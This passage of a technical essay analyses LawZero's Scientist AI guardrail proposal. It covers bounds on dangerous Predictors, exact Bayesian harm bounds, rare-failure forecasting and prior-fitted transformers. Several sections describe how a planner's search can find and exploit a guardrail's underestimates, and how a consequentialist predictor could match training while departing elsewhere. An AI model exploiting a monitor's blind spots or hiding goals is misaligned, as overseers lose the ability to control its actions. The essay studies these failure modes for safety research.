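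- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, suppose there are two bands, and that before training one Predictor in a million is dangerous in band A and four in a million in band B. If C_bad is 10, the shares after training are at most 10 in a million in band A and 40 in a million in band B. If training ends in band A 30% of the time and in band B 70% of the time, the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 31 in a million. The theorem's bound is 40 in a million because it applies the worse band's limit to both bands.

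Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once Requirement 5.23 supplies a finite C_bad. Even with a finite C_bad, the theorem rules out nothing if the product of C_bad and R_shell is above 1. They also note that neither quantity is directly computable in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate for a well-trained Predictor, because networks with random weights almost never have a loss that low. They suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

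They expect R_shell to be small mainly because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 responses per user to cause severe harm to 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal about consequences and so does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors.

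The chatbot figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it assumes the errors are independent, and errors in a single network often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a thousand underestimates slow psychological harm in general, that Predictor could make all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous Predictors would be about one in a thousand.

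A Predictor can be dangerous without a hidden goal, because the definition refers only to its effects. A widespread blind spot therefore falls within the theorem if it causes enough harm. The preprint excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes, but the mistakes from such a blind spot are honest and still correlated, so the theorem covers them while the argument for small numbers does not.

Training could also make such blind spots more common. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor whose answers start near 50% is far from reporting a dangerously low risk. But if most training queries about harm concern harmless actions, the network learns to give low estimates, and it may also give them for actions it has never encountered. The share of dangerous Predictors could then grow even without any training signal about consequences.

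LawZero expects a coordinated pattern of errors to raise the training loss substantially, but the increase depends on how the queries are weighted. In the example with a million safety queries, each with a weight of 0.00000001, if the chatbot guardrail makes 10,000 errors of 1.46 nats each, they add only about 0.00015 to the average loss.

### Flat directions

An appendix to the preprint gives a more detailed bound for each loss band. After training, the share of dangerous Predictors in a band is at most

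exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well the features that guide training happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. K_μ measures how far the random starting weights favour them compared with a neutral reference distribution. N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. The last term depends on d, which is roughly the number of possible queries, and Ψ, which measures how quickly harmful error patterns become rarer as d increases. Because d is enormous, this term can make the bound extremely small even if the other terms are fairly large.

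Suppose 100 of a million queries matter for a particular harm, and a Predictor can be dangerous only if at least 0.1% of its total squared error falls on those 100. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, those queries receive 0.01% of the total on average. By the preprint's formula for this case, the probability of reaching 0.1% is at most about 10⁻³⁰⁵.

According to Remark B.4, this advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie along flat directions, where changing the Predictor's answers barely changes the loss. Such errors can then be common among Predictors with the same loss, and Ψ may be close to zero.

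Queries with a low training weight produce such directions, and a query with zero weight produces a completely flat one. Suppose each of the 100 harm queries has a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary query. The squared error on a harm query can then be 100 times as large for the same loss, so the typical share rises from 0.01% to about 1%. A typical Predictor in the band is then well above the 0.1% threshold, so the bound no longer excludes it and the factor of 10⁻³⁰⁵ no longer applies. This alone doesn't make the Predictor dangerous, since its errors would also have to be underestimates in the right places.

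The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare therefore can't replace coverage. It works only if harmful errors noticeably affect the loss, and a minimum total weight for safety queries doesn't ensure that each harmful error does.

Readers who reject Requirement 5.23 can still use a simpler result, that the system becomes as safe as one using the exact posterior as computation grows without limit. This result relies on Assumption 4.13 and also assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole deployment. Blocking individual risky answers may not achieve this. For example, if 100 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases add up, a risk of 1% becomes 99.6%.

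### Objections about untrained queries

LawZero describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only goals or harmful patterns that arise inside the Predictor. It excludes isolated unintended errors, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. These exclusions matter most where a single wrong answer could cause serious harm, such as when a guardrail approves an experiment that releases a dangerous pathogen.

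One objection is that a predictor may do anything outside its training distribution, including pursue a goal. A version of this objection appears in the discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. One participant pointed out that real predictors are models fitted to past observations, not agents locked in a box. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. The exchange isn't about LawZero's design, but it shows a limit of the uniqueness argument, because a consequentialist could match the posterior on every training query, with the same training loss as an honest predictor, and depart from the posterior on other queries.

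The best reply is that leaving the answers to untrained queries open doesn't give the Predictor a reason to choose harmful ones. Very few of the possible answers would advance a particular plan, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward those answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden optimizer would have to show up in the Explainer's proposals or make a coherent set of prediction errors, which the objective penalizes. These arguments make accidental scheming less plausible, although the penalty is weak where training covers few queries. They do much less to rule out ordinary errors. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no goals, but such a model can still miss a storm unlike any in its records.

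A related objection is that Bayesian uncertainty isn't guaranteed on untrained queries either. The exact posterior would reflect the lack of evidence about an unfamiliar action, but the system has only the network's approximation. If the network reports a 0.1% risk, we can't tell from the number alone whether it is close to the posterior or a poor extrapolation.

According to Appendix C.2 of the preprint, the accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Short of that limit, Bengio and colleagues would average over the Explainer's proposals, add a safety margin proportional to the approximation error, and have the system abstain when uncertainty is large. The 2025 proposal similarly suggests putting a confidence interval around each estimated probability. If the interval for an action ran from 0.1% to 40%, a guardrail that compared the upper bound with a 1% threshold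 would block it.

This policy is sensible if the system can detect when its approximation is poor. But the preprint's margin covers most queries but not all, and the exceptions may be the unfamiliar ones. A network trained to estimate the error has the same coverage problem as the Predictor. If that network gives an interval of 0.05% to 0.3% for an action whose true posterior risk is 30%, the guardrail approves the action.

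A check that doesn't depend on the same training would help more. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a complement to wider assurance measures and proposes connecting its predictions to independent verification and operational controls. For an action that nobody has tried, the verifier would need some other way to judge the risk, such as a simulation or a small contained test.

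## Questions about catastrophe put to a guardrail

LawZero expects its guardrail to examine the actions of other AI systems and block those that may cause harm. Suppose a planner, an AI system that searches for actions to achieve a goal, proposes installing new control software on a national power grid. The evidence x describes the grid and the update. The target y is the statement that the update will cause a catastrophe, such as a blackout lasting months. The guardrail blocks the update if the network's estimate of the probability of y given x is above 1%.

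Training probably included few queries like this one, for three reasons. Blackouts of this length are rare or absent in the records, the software is new, and the planner may have picked this update from thousands of candidates because the guardrail underestimated its harm.

### Rare events and new circumstances

If training draws its queries from records of past events, then events that are rare in the records are also rare in training. Suppose each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a query about a months-long blackout, and training makes 100 million draws. The probability that no such query ever appears is

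(1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. Three billion draws would reduce this to 5%, but one or two appearances would still do little to constrain the network's answer.

Drawing more training examples doesn't help with software written after the records ended, because queries describing it have zero weight in training. The network has to extrapolate from older updates. Suppose the records describe 10,000 updates that each changed one substation, and none caused a long blackout. An estimated blackout probability near zero fits all of them, but it may be badly wrong for new software that controls every substation at once.

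### A planner selects the guardrail's mistakes

Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes only one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If a planner's search includes 1,000 harmful actions, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%.

This can happen without any deception by the planner. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 versions of the update, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail passes all the safe ones. If the planner picked at random among the approved versions, it would pick a harmful one about once in 9,000 times. But suppose the harmful versions save the most money because they cut the grid's safety reserves. If the planner picks the approved version with the largest savings, it will pick a harmful one whenever any gets through, which happens 63% of the time with the same guardrail error rate.

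A better guardrail helps only if its error rate falls faster than the number of actions searched grows. If it misjudges one harmful action in a million, a search over 1,000 harmful actions has about a 0.1% chance of finding a mistake, but a search over a million has a 63% chance.

The guardrail's errors may not be independent. If 1,000 versions of an update all depend on the same weakness in the network, the guardrail may pass all of them or none. The planner then has only a 0.1% chance of finding a mistake, but if it finds one, every version gets through. A planner that tries very different kinds of action is closer to the independent case, and one that learns from each rejection could find a mistake more often than either calculation suggests. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing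 actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### What an exact Bayesian guardrail could guarantee

The same paper proves bounds on harm for a guardrail that can compute posteriors exactly. It starts from a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. The highest estimate of harm from any of these theories is at least as high as the correct one, whereas the average could be lower. Because some theories are much less plausible than others, the bounds weight each theory by its posterior probability.

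The simpler bound applies when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Suppose theory A is true:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.6 | 20% | 0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 |
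| C | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |

The guardrail picks B and treats the risk as 90%, which is above the true 20%. Its estimate is never too low once the true theory has the highest posterior, because any theory with a larger product but a smaller posterior must predict more harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the true theory will reach the highest posterior and stay there.

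The bound can fail when there is too little data, and the amount needed is not specified. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 90%, its product is 0.09. A false theory with a posterior of 0.9 and a 20% probability of harm has a product of 0.18, so the guardrail picks it and reports 20%.

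Observations also stop being independent when an agent chooses its actions based on earlier results, which the second bound allows for. It relies on a result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and the theories above it. With α = 0.2, it would keep theories A and B in the table and drop C, which has only 0.1 of the total. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, this number is at least as high as the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ.

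This guarantee covers all times and all actions together. If the true theory is among those the guardrail kept, no action has a true risk above the guardrail's estimate, so a planner won't find an underestimate no matter how long it searches. An exact guardrail would therefore solve the selection problem.

Both bounds hold only if the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. The second can also be extremely cautious. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and the guardrail would have to consider almost every theory that the data hadn't effectively ruled out. One of those theories would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

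Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a small game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards. An explosion ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the options that looked most attractive were also the most dangerous. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. The guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost everything when α was small, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rejected very little when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories. The experiment didn't test a neural network's approximation of the posterior, because the game had only 1,024 possible reward rules and the posterior could be computed exactly.

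The paper also considers accidents that corrupt the record of harm. A severe catastrophe might do this by destroying the instruments that would have recorded it. While recording works, the theory "harm occurred" and the theory "the record says harm occurred" make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours one over the other. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both. It can then block a first attempt to tamper with the record, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

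### What is lost when a network approximates the posterior

Bengio and colleagues suggest using amortized inference to make these computations feasible, but their proofs assume exact posteriors. They warn that approximating the set of theories retained for the second bound is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio considers missing a plausible theory the most serious error a network can make. Including a false theory mostly makes the guardrail too cautious, and further training can correct slightly wrong probabilities.

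In the grid example, suppose the exact posterior assigns a 30% probability to a theory on which the new software can shut down every substation at once, but the network assigns it a probability of one in a million. With α = 0.00005, the exact guardrail would keep the theory and block the update, but the network's version would drop the theory. Checking the network by drawing 10,000 theories from it would probably not help, because there is a 99% chance that the dropped theory wouldn't be among them. Bengio therefore proposes also drawing theories from a second, more exploratory generator.

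The approximation also takes away the guarantee's coverage of every action, and a planner may select the actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Ordinary testing before release won't find many of these mistakes. If a failure has a probability far below 1/n, a test with n samples will almost always miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

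The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has acknowledged a similar limit on training. Good average performance bounds only average quality, so something else has to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. This holds even when training and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose a predictor gives a catastrophic answer once in 10 million queries. It has about a 90% chance of answering a million training queries without a catastrophic answer, but about a 63% chance of giving at least one in 10 million deployment queries.

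Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before they appear. They measured the probability that a prompt produces a harmful output, not only whether it does so in a test. A prompt that fails to produce chemical-weapon instructions in a test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing them. They found that the highest of these probabilities tend to grow predictably as the number of prompts increases.

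For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so it forecasts a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

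Researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two Claude models from 2024 along with their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

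These results are useful to a developer who expects many more queries of a familiar kind, but less so for the grid query. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they don't study adversaries who adapt to the model. A planner that searches for actions the guardrail will approve changes the distribution. The method also needs the test to show some sign of the failure. If the network is accurate on every familiar update and wrong only about software that controls all substations, the familiar updates contain no trend to extrapolate.

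Newer methods estimate much smaller probabilities directly. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a language model's weights to make a chosen failure more common, then correct for the change when estimating how often the original model fails. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. However, the method estimates how often random sampling produces a bad output from one fixed prompt. A guardrail that always gives the same answer to the same query has no such randomness, so its danger depends on which queries it gets wrong.

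*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies rare failures across inputs, which is closer to the guardrail's problem. It estimates how often a small transformer's top output is a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods that search for inputs producing the token often find none, so they estimate zero. The paper's alternative works on the network's internal activations and breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps with a 10% probability each give a combined probability of one in a billion. Which method did best depended on the penalty for underestimating. When that penalty was high, an older method that tended to overestimate could do best, and such a method would suit a guardrail.

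All these methods need a way to recognize a failure. This is easy when a failure is an output that contains a certain token. But to recognize that a guardrail has wrongly approved the grid update, an evaluator needs to know the posterior probability of harm, and if anyone could compute that reliably, the guardrail could use it directly. The methods can still be tested on artificial problems with known posteriors, but good results there may not carry over to the grid.

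### Training on catastrophes that never happened

The best reply to these objections is that the network doesn't need examples of real catastrophes. Unlike a classifier that learns from past disasters, an amortized network learns to approximate the posterior, so it can train on any query that its designer can write and its model can answer.

Suppose the update can cause a months-long blackout only if it sets the protective switches wrongly (2%), the operators then fail to notice (10%), and the generators that restart the grid also fail (5%). If these probabilities are right and each is conditional on the earlier failures, the probability of catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.01%. Records may contain many examples of each failure but none of all three together. In their 2026 preprint, Bengio and colleagues assume that future events share causal mechanisms with past ones, which is meant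 to make this kind of inference possible.

The designer can also make such queries as common as necessary. If 1% of 100 million training draws are about grid catastrophes, the network trains on a million of them, even though drawing from the records would probably have produced none. This doesn't bias the answers upward, because the posterior stays the same. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating questions about interventions from sampled pieces of causal models, which would let the network train on actions nobody has taken. For rare events with well-understood mechanisms, this is a strong answer to the coverage problem.

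Training on safety queries requires the designer to know which queries to write. A million queries about faulty switches and failed generators may teach the network little about software that fails in some other way. LawZero's minimum total weight for safety queries doesn't specify which dangers they should cover. The designer could bring training closer to deployment by adding the planner's own proposals to the training queries. But this would change the guardrail, and the planner's search could then find different mistakes.

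Training also needs a signal that pushes the answer toward the posterior. In the coin problem, the simulator always provides the right label. For the grid, the system has to sample a theory of how the grid works and compute its prediction. A yes-or-no outcome gives a noisy signal, since even with a 1% risk of harm, ten simulated outcomes would all be harmless about 90% of the time. Using each theory's probability of harm as the training target would reduce this noise.

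A missing theory causes a harder problem. Suppose one fault in the new software would set the switches wrongly, hide the problem from the operators and disable the restart generators. If that fault has a probability of 2%, the risk of catastrophe is at least 2%, and the guardrail should block the update. But if training never draws a theory that includes this fault, the three failures will still be treated as independent, and the network will learn that the risk is 0.01%. Training on a million more queries about the update would only make the network give that answer more consistently.

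## Prior-fitted transformers given tasks outside their pretraining prior

For problems much simpler than the power-grid update, the exact Bayesian answer is known, and researchers have compared it with networks' answers on tasks outside their training prior. Most of the networks are prior-fitted networks or small transformers that learn the same way.

On a task outside its pretraining prior, a prior-fitted transformer may still follow the posterior under that prior, even if that posterior fits the task badly. It may instead follow a broader rule that fits the task better, or do neither.

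### Training on a prior over tasks

A prior-fitted network takes a whole dataset as evidence. Its designer writes a prior over tasks, where a task is a rule for generating labelled rows. Training follows the same loop as in the coin problem, except that each step draws a task, such as a particular curve, and generates a random number of rows from it plus one extra. The network receives all the rows, with the extra row's label removed, and predicts that label.

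After training, the network's weights stay fixed. A user supplies the labelled rows of a real dataset, called the context, and the network predicts the label of a new row in a single pass. This is in-context learning, which language models also do when a prompt contains worked examples. TabPFN uses it to predict missing entries in tables such as medical records.

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, derive the optimum of this training from the same identity as in the coin problem. Here the right answer is the posterior predictive distribution:

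p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, task) · p(task | D)

Each task in the prior implies a probability for the missing label y of a row with features x. The formula averages these probabilities, weighting each task by its posterior probability given the context D. The network outputs the average but not the weights. As in the coin problem, the loss determines the network's output only for datasets that training can generate.

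The formula also assumes that the features of a row carry no information about the labelling rule. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that common priors break this assumption. In an example from Lin and Lee's *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), one group of tasks has labels that rise with the feature and features usually near +1, while the other has labels that fall with the feature and features usually near −1. A single unlabelled row at −1 is then evidence for falling labels. If the real task has rising labels and features near −1, the features point to the wrong group. Kobialka and colleagues find that when the truth lies outside the prior's support, such a prior can favour a better fit to the features at the expense of the labels.

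Lin and Lee derived the exact posterior for priors made of several groups of linear tasks. The first few labelled examples mainly change the weights of the groups, and further examples also shift the estimate within each group. The error can therefore rise at first, as weight shifts to a wrong group, and fall later. They offer this as a possible explanation for the same pattern in large language models. They also predicted that a model given examples with biased labels would do well at first, by using a skill it already had, and get worse once it had enough examples to learn the bias. They observed this in four language models or model families, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

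### Combining training functions as the posterior does

Müller and colleagues trained small transformers on priors over finite sets of functions, so the exact posterior predictive could be computed as a sum. Each training dataset had between 1 and 100 noisy points.

The first prior contained only step functions, which jump once from one level to another. When the points lay along a sloping line, the network predicted an almost smooth slope. The exact posterior has the same shape, because many step functions with jumps in different places fit the points about equally well, and their average rises gradually.

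A second prior contained sine waves of a single frequency, shifted left or right by different amounts. Given points from a wave of another frequency, the network predicted a nearly flat line. The exact posterior is flat too, so this is not a failure of the network. No shift fits the points well, so many shifts keep some weight, and the peaks and troughs of the shifted waves cancel out.

In one experiment, half the functions in the prior were sine waves and half were sloped lines. Given points from a wave on a gentle slope, a combination absent from the prior, the network predicted a sloped wave. The exact posterior did too, because an average of waves and lines can have both features. Longer training brought the network closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns. On steeper slopes, the eight best networks all predicted a larger wave than the posterior did. Hülskamp and colleagues found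 that averaging independently trained networks consistently improves predictions, but averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share.

Earlier work had suggested that transformers couldn't combine function classes in this way. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studied transformers trained on mixtures of function classes. As Müller and colleagues summarize it, the study found no built-in preference that makes transformers especially good at tasks outside their training distribution. The two findings are compatible because the sloped wave requires no special ability. It follows from the posterior as long as both waves and lines keep substantial weight.

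Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran a stricter test by calculating in advance how badly the posterior would do on unfamiliar data. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol in random sequences. Each of the 64 symbols stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers changed independently of each other. In the test, they shuffled the meanings of the symbols, which destroyed this independence. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence predicts less well because of this mistake, however long the sequence gets.

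For one set of sequences, they calculated that this cost would approach 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor's loss was 2.299 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. For sequences with weaker patterns, the differences were 1.039 and 1.040 bits.

They also replaced the rules for one or both numbers partway through a sequence. In theory, replacing both should increase the loss by twice as much as replacing one. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits and the transformer's was 0.350. This is weaker evidence, because any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling.

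These results best support the view that a network follows the posterior under its pretraining prior, even on data the prior describes badly. But they compare average losses, and Feder and Urbanke caution that equal losses don't show that the network computes a posterior.

How closely the transformers matched the exact posterior also depended on their size and training. In a harder version of the task, the link between symbols and pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the exact posterior.

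### When the posterior itself misleads

Following the posterior helps only if the prior includes something close to the truth. In an example from Müller and colleagues, the prior gives equal probability to a coin landing heads 30% or 60% of the time, but the real coin is fair. Suppose exactly half the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Posterior probability of the 60% coin | Predicted probability of heads |
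|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 66% | 49.8% |
| 20 | 79% | 53.8% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 60.0% |

Each head-tail pair multiplies the odds of the 60% coin by 0.24/0.21, or about 1.14. After ten tosses, the weighted average of the two wrong coins happens to be almost correct. More tosses then make the prediction worse, because the posterior concentrates on whichever wrong coin is closer to the truth.

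Every sequence of tosses has positive probability under this prior, so the posterior always exists and training can cover it. The uniqueness argument holds here, but a perfectly trained network would still report the wrong answer, 60%, with great confidence.

The posterior may also fail to produce an average of functions that would fit the data perfectly. Müller and colleagues used a prior of single steps, up or down, and data that stepped up and then back down. An equal average of an up step and a down step would reproduce this bump. But each step alone fits part of the data very badly, so neither gets much weight, and the posterior stays much too flat even with more data.

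Nagler proves that, under certain conditions, the exact posterior predictive converges to the member of the prior closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. A broad prior may contain a member close enough that the difference doesn't matter, but otherwise the error can be systematic. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes this problem for treatment effect estimates, which a mismatch between the synthetic training data and the real process can bias.

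### When a network follows a broader rule

A network can also do better than the posterior of its training prior by departing from it. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Each task is one set of weights. They drew the training tasks from a fixed list and varied its length, while keeping the total number of training sequences the same.

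The exact posterior for such a list gives probability only to the tasks on it. Given data from a new task, it concentrates on the closest task on the list, just as the posterior for the fair coin concentrated on 60%. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error on the training tasks closely matched the exact posterior's, and the transformer couldn't solve new tasks. With a much longer list, it no longer matched the posterior and could solve new tasks. For a smaller transformer, the change came at about 2,900 tasks. Above that number, its learning curves resembled those of a transformer trained on unlimited tasks.

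The network behaved roughly as if its prior contained all linear tasks, although it was trained on a finite list of them. Raventós and colleagues conclude that its ability to learn new tasks depends on this departure from the optimum for its training distribution. The smaller transformer's learning curves were similar after 500,000 and 2 million training steps, so unfinished training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

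This result is a problem for the uniqueness argument. The objective had a single optimum, but the network didn't reach it, even on its training tasks. Deviating from the optimum helped on new linear tasks, but the loss didn't reward it, so the deviation must have come from the architecture or the optimizer. Neither is guaranteed to help on other problems.

Müller and colleagues saw something similar with the sloped wave. As they supplied more points, the exact posterior stopped combining waves with lines and converged to a wrong function, but the network still predicted a sloped wave. The number of points was within the network's training range, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference. The network predicted the data better than the exact posterior did because it approximated that posterior badly.

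### When a network follows neither

The network's departures from the posterior were less useful on less probable data. For the prior over single steps, Müller and colleagues moved the levels in the data further apart, which made the dataset steadily less probable. The network matched the posterior on probable datasets, but on improbable ones it based its predictions on the nearest point. The posterior still existed for these improbable datasets, but training had almost never included anything like them. Copying the nearest point can be reasonable when neighbouring labels are similar, but it ignores what the prior implies about the shape of the function.

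The result is less predictable when the evidence has zero probability. Müller and colleagues trained 100 ordinary small networks to label the input 0 as 0 and the input 1 as 1. All were accurate on those two inputs, but their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely with the random seed. Adding a little noise to the training inputs, which gives every value in between positive density, made the networks' outputs much more similar.

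A network can also fail on data that training covers well. Müller and colleagues trained a prior-fitted network on coins whose probability of heads ranged from 1% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. If every toss so far was heads, the correct probability of another head is about 66% after one toss and 91% after ten. The network's prediction stayed the same however many heads it received. Ten heads in a row aren't rare under this prior, since about 9% of ten-toss datasets are all heads.

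The cause is the architecture, so more training wouldn't fix it. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines its inputs, computes a weighted average, and the average of ten identical inputs is the same as the average of one. The transformer in this experiment also had no information about each input's position, so it couldn't count them. A Deep Sets network, which adds instead of averaging, could represent the count.

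### Datasets larger than any in training

A table of 5,000 ordinary rows has a well-defined posterior under the same prior over tasks. But the original TabPFN was trained only on tables of up to 1,023 rows, so its pretraining distribution π gives zero weight to larger ones. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore count dataset sizes beyond the training range as outside the support of π.

Nagler explains why TabPFN improves on these tables anyway by distinguishing variance from bias. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different sample of rows, and bias is the error that remains after averaging the prediction over all possible samples.

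Suppose a simple predictor estimates the probability of a label for a new row by the label's frequency among all rows within a fixed distance of it. The true probability is 90% at the new row but averages 80% over the neighbourhood. With 100 rows in the neighbourhood, the estimate typically varies by about 4 percentage points around 80%. With 10,000 rows, it varies by only 0.4 points, but it is still biased 10 points too low.

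Nagler shows that the variance of a one-layer transformer shrinks for a similar reason. Its attention weights add up to 1, so each row's share shrinks as the table grows. If changing one row moves the prediction by at most a constant divided by n^α, where n is the number of rows, the random error is at most of order n^(1/2−α), which goes to zero whenever α is above 1/2. For the transformer, α is 1, so quadrupling the number of rows roughly halves the random error. The result holds for any fixed, finite network weights, so it doesn't depend on what the network learned in training.

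Attention always gives some weight to distant rows, which can bias predictions when those rows follow a different pattern from the rows near the query. Training can tune the rest of the network to compensate, but only at the dataset sizes it covers.

Nagler tested the original TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets with five features. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows, as the theory predicts. The bias fell until about 1,000 rows, close to the largest dataset size used in pretraining, and then levelled off. He then gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, 22 out of 1,000 or 60 out of 10,000. The bias then continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher. Using only nearby rows also keeps the number of rows within the pretraining range.

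On a very large table, a prior-fitted network may make nearly the same predictions for every new sample of rows, and they may all be wrong in the same way. The exact posterior can also concentrate on a wrong answer, but only when the prior lacks a good match for the truth, whereas the network's bias can persist even when the prior includes the true task.

### Real tables and real text

For real data nobody knows the exact posterior, so tests measure only how well the network predicts. Many of these tests also involve a different kind of mismatch, in which the context comes from one population and the new rows from another. Standard training draws the context and the new rows from the same task, so even an exact posterior could do worse on the new population.

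Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN. They compared each model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, on rows from the same population as the context and on rows from a different population. In one task, the models predicted whether people in the southern United States voted, using context from other regions. ROC-AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the different population, and the largest losses were on a task about lead in children's blood, where the populations differed in household poverty.

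Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse, but they also report a few slightly negative gaps, which would mean small improvements. They find that models pretrained on real data are no more robust than those pretrained on synthetic data. That comparison is hard to trust because they put Google's TabFM in the real-data group but describe its training data as synthetic.

The small losses in ROC-AUC may also understate how much worse a guardrail would perform, because ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. If a network halved every estimated risk, its ROC-AUC wouldn't change, but a guardrail that blocks actions above 1% risk would start approving actions previously estimated at 1.5%.

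Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN averaged 79.6% accuracy across three US states but reached only 66.8% for the worst-served group. The newer TabPFN-3.5 reached only 67.1% for that group. Adapting TabPFN to the problem raised the group's accuracy to 71.1% and lowered the average by less than half a percentage point, so part of this gap was correctable. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) sorts the effects of distribution shifts on 14 datasets into four levels, from benign to catastrophic.

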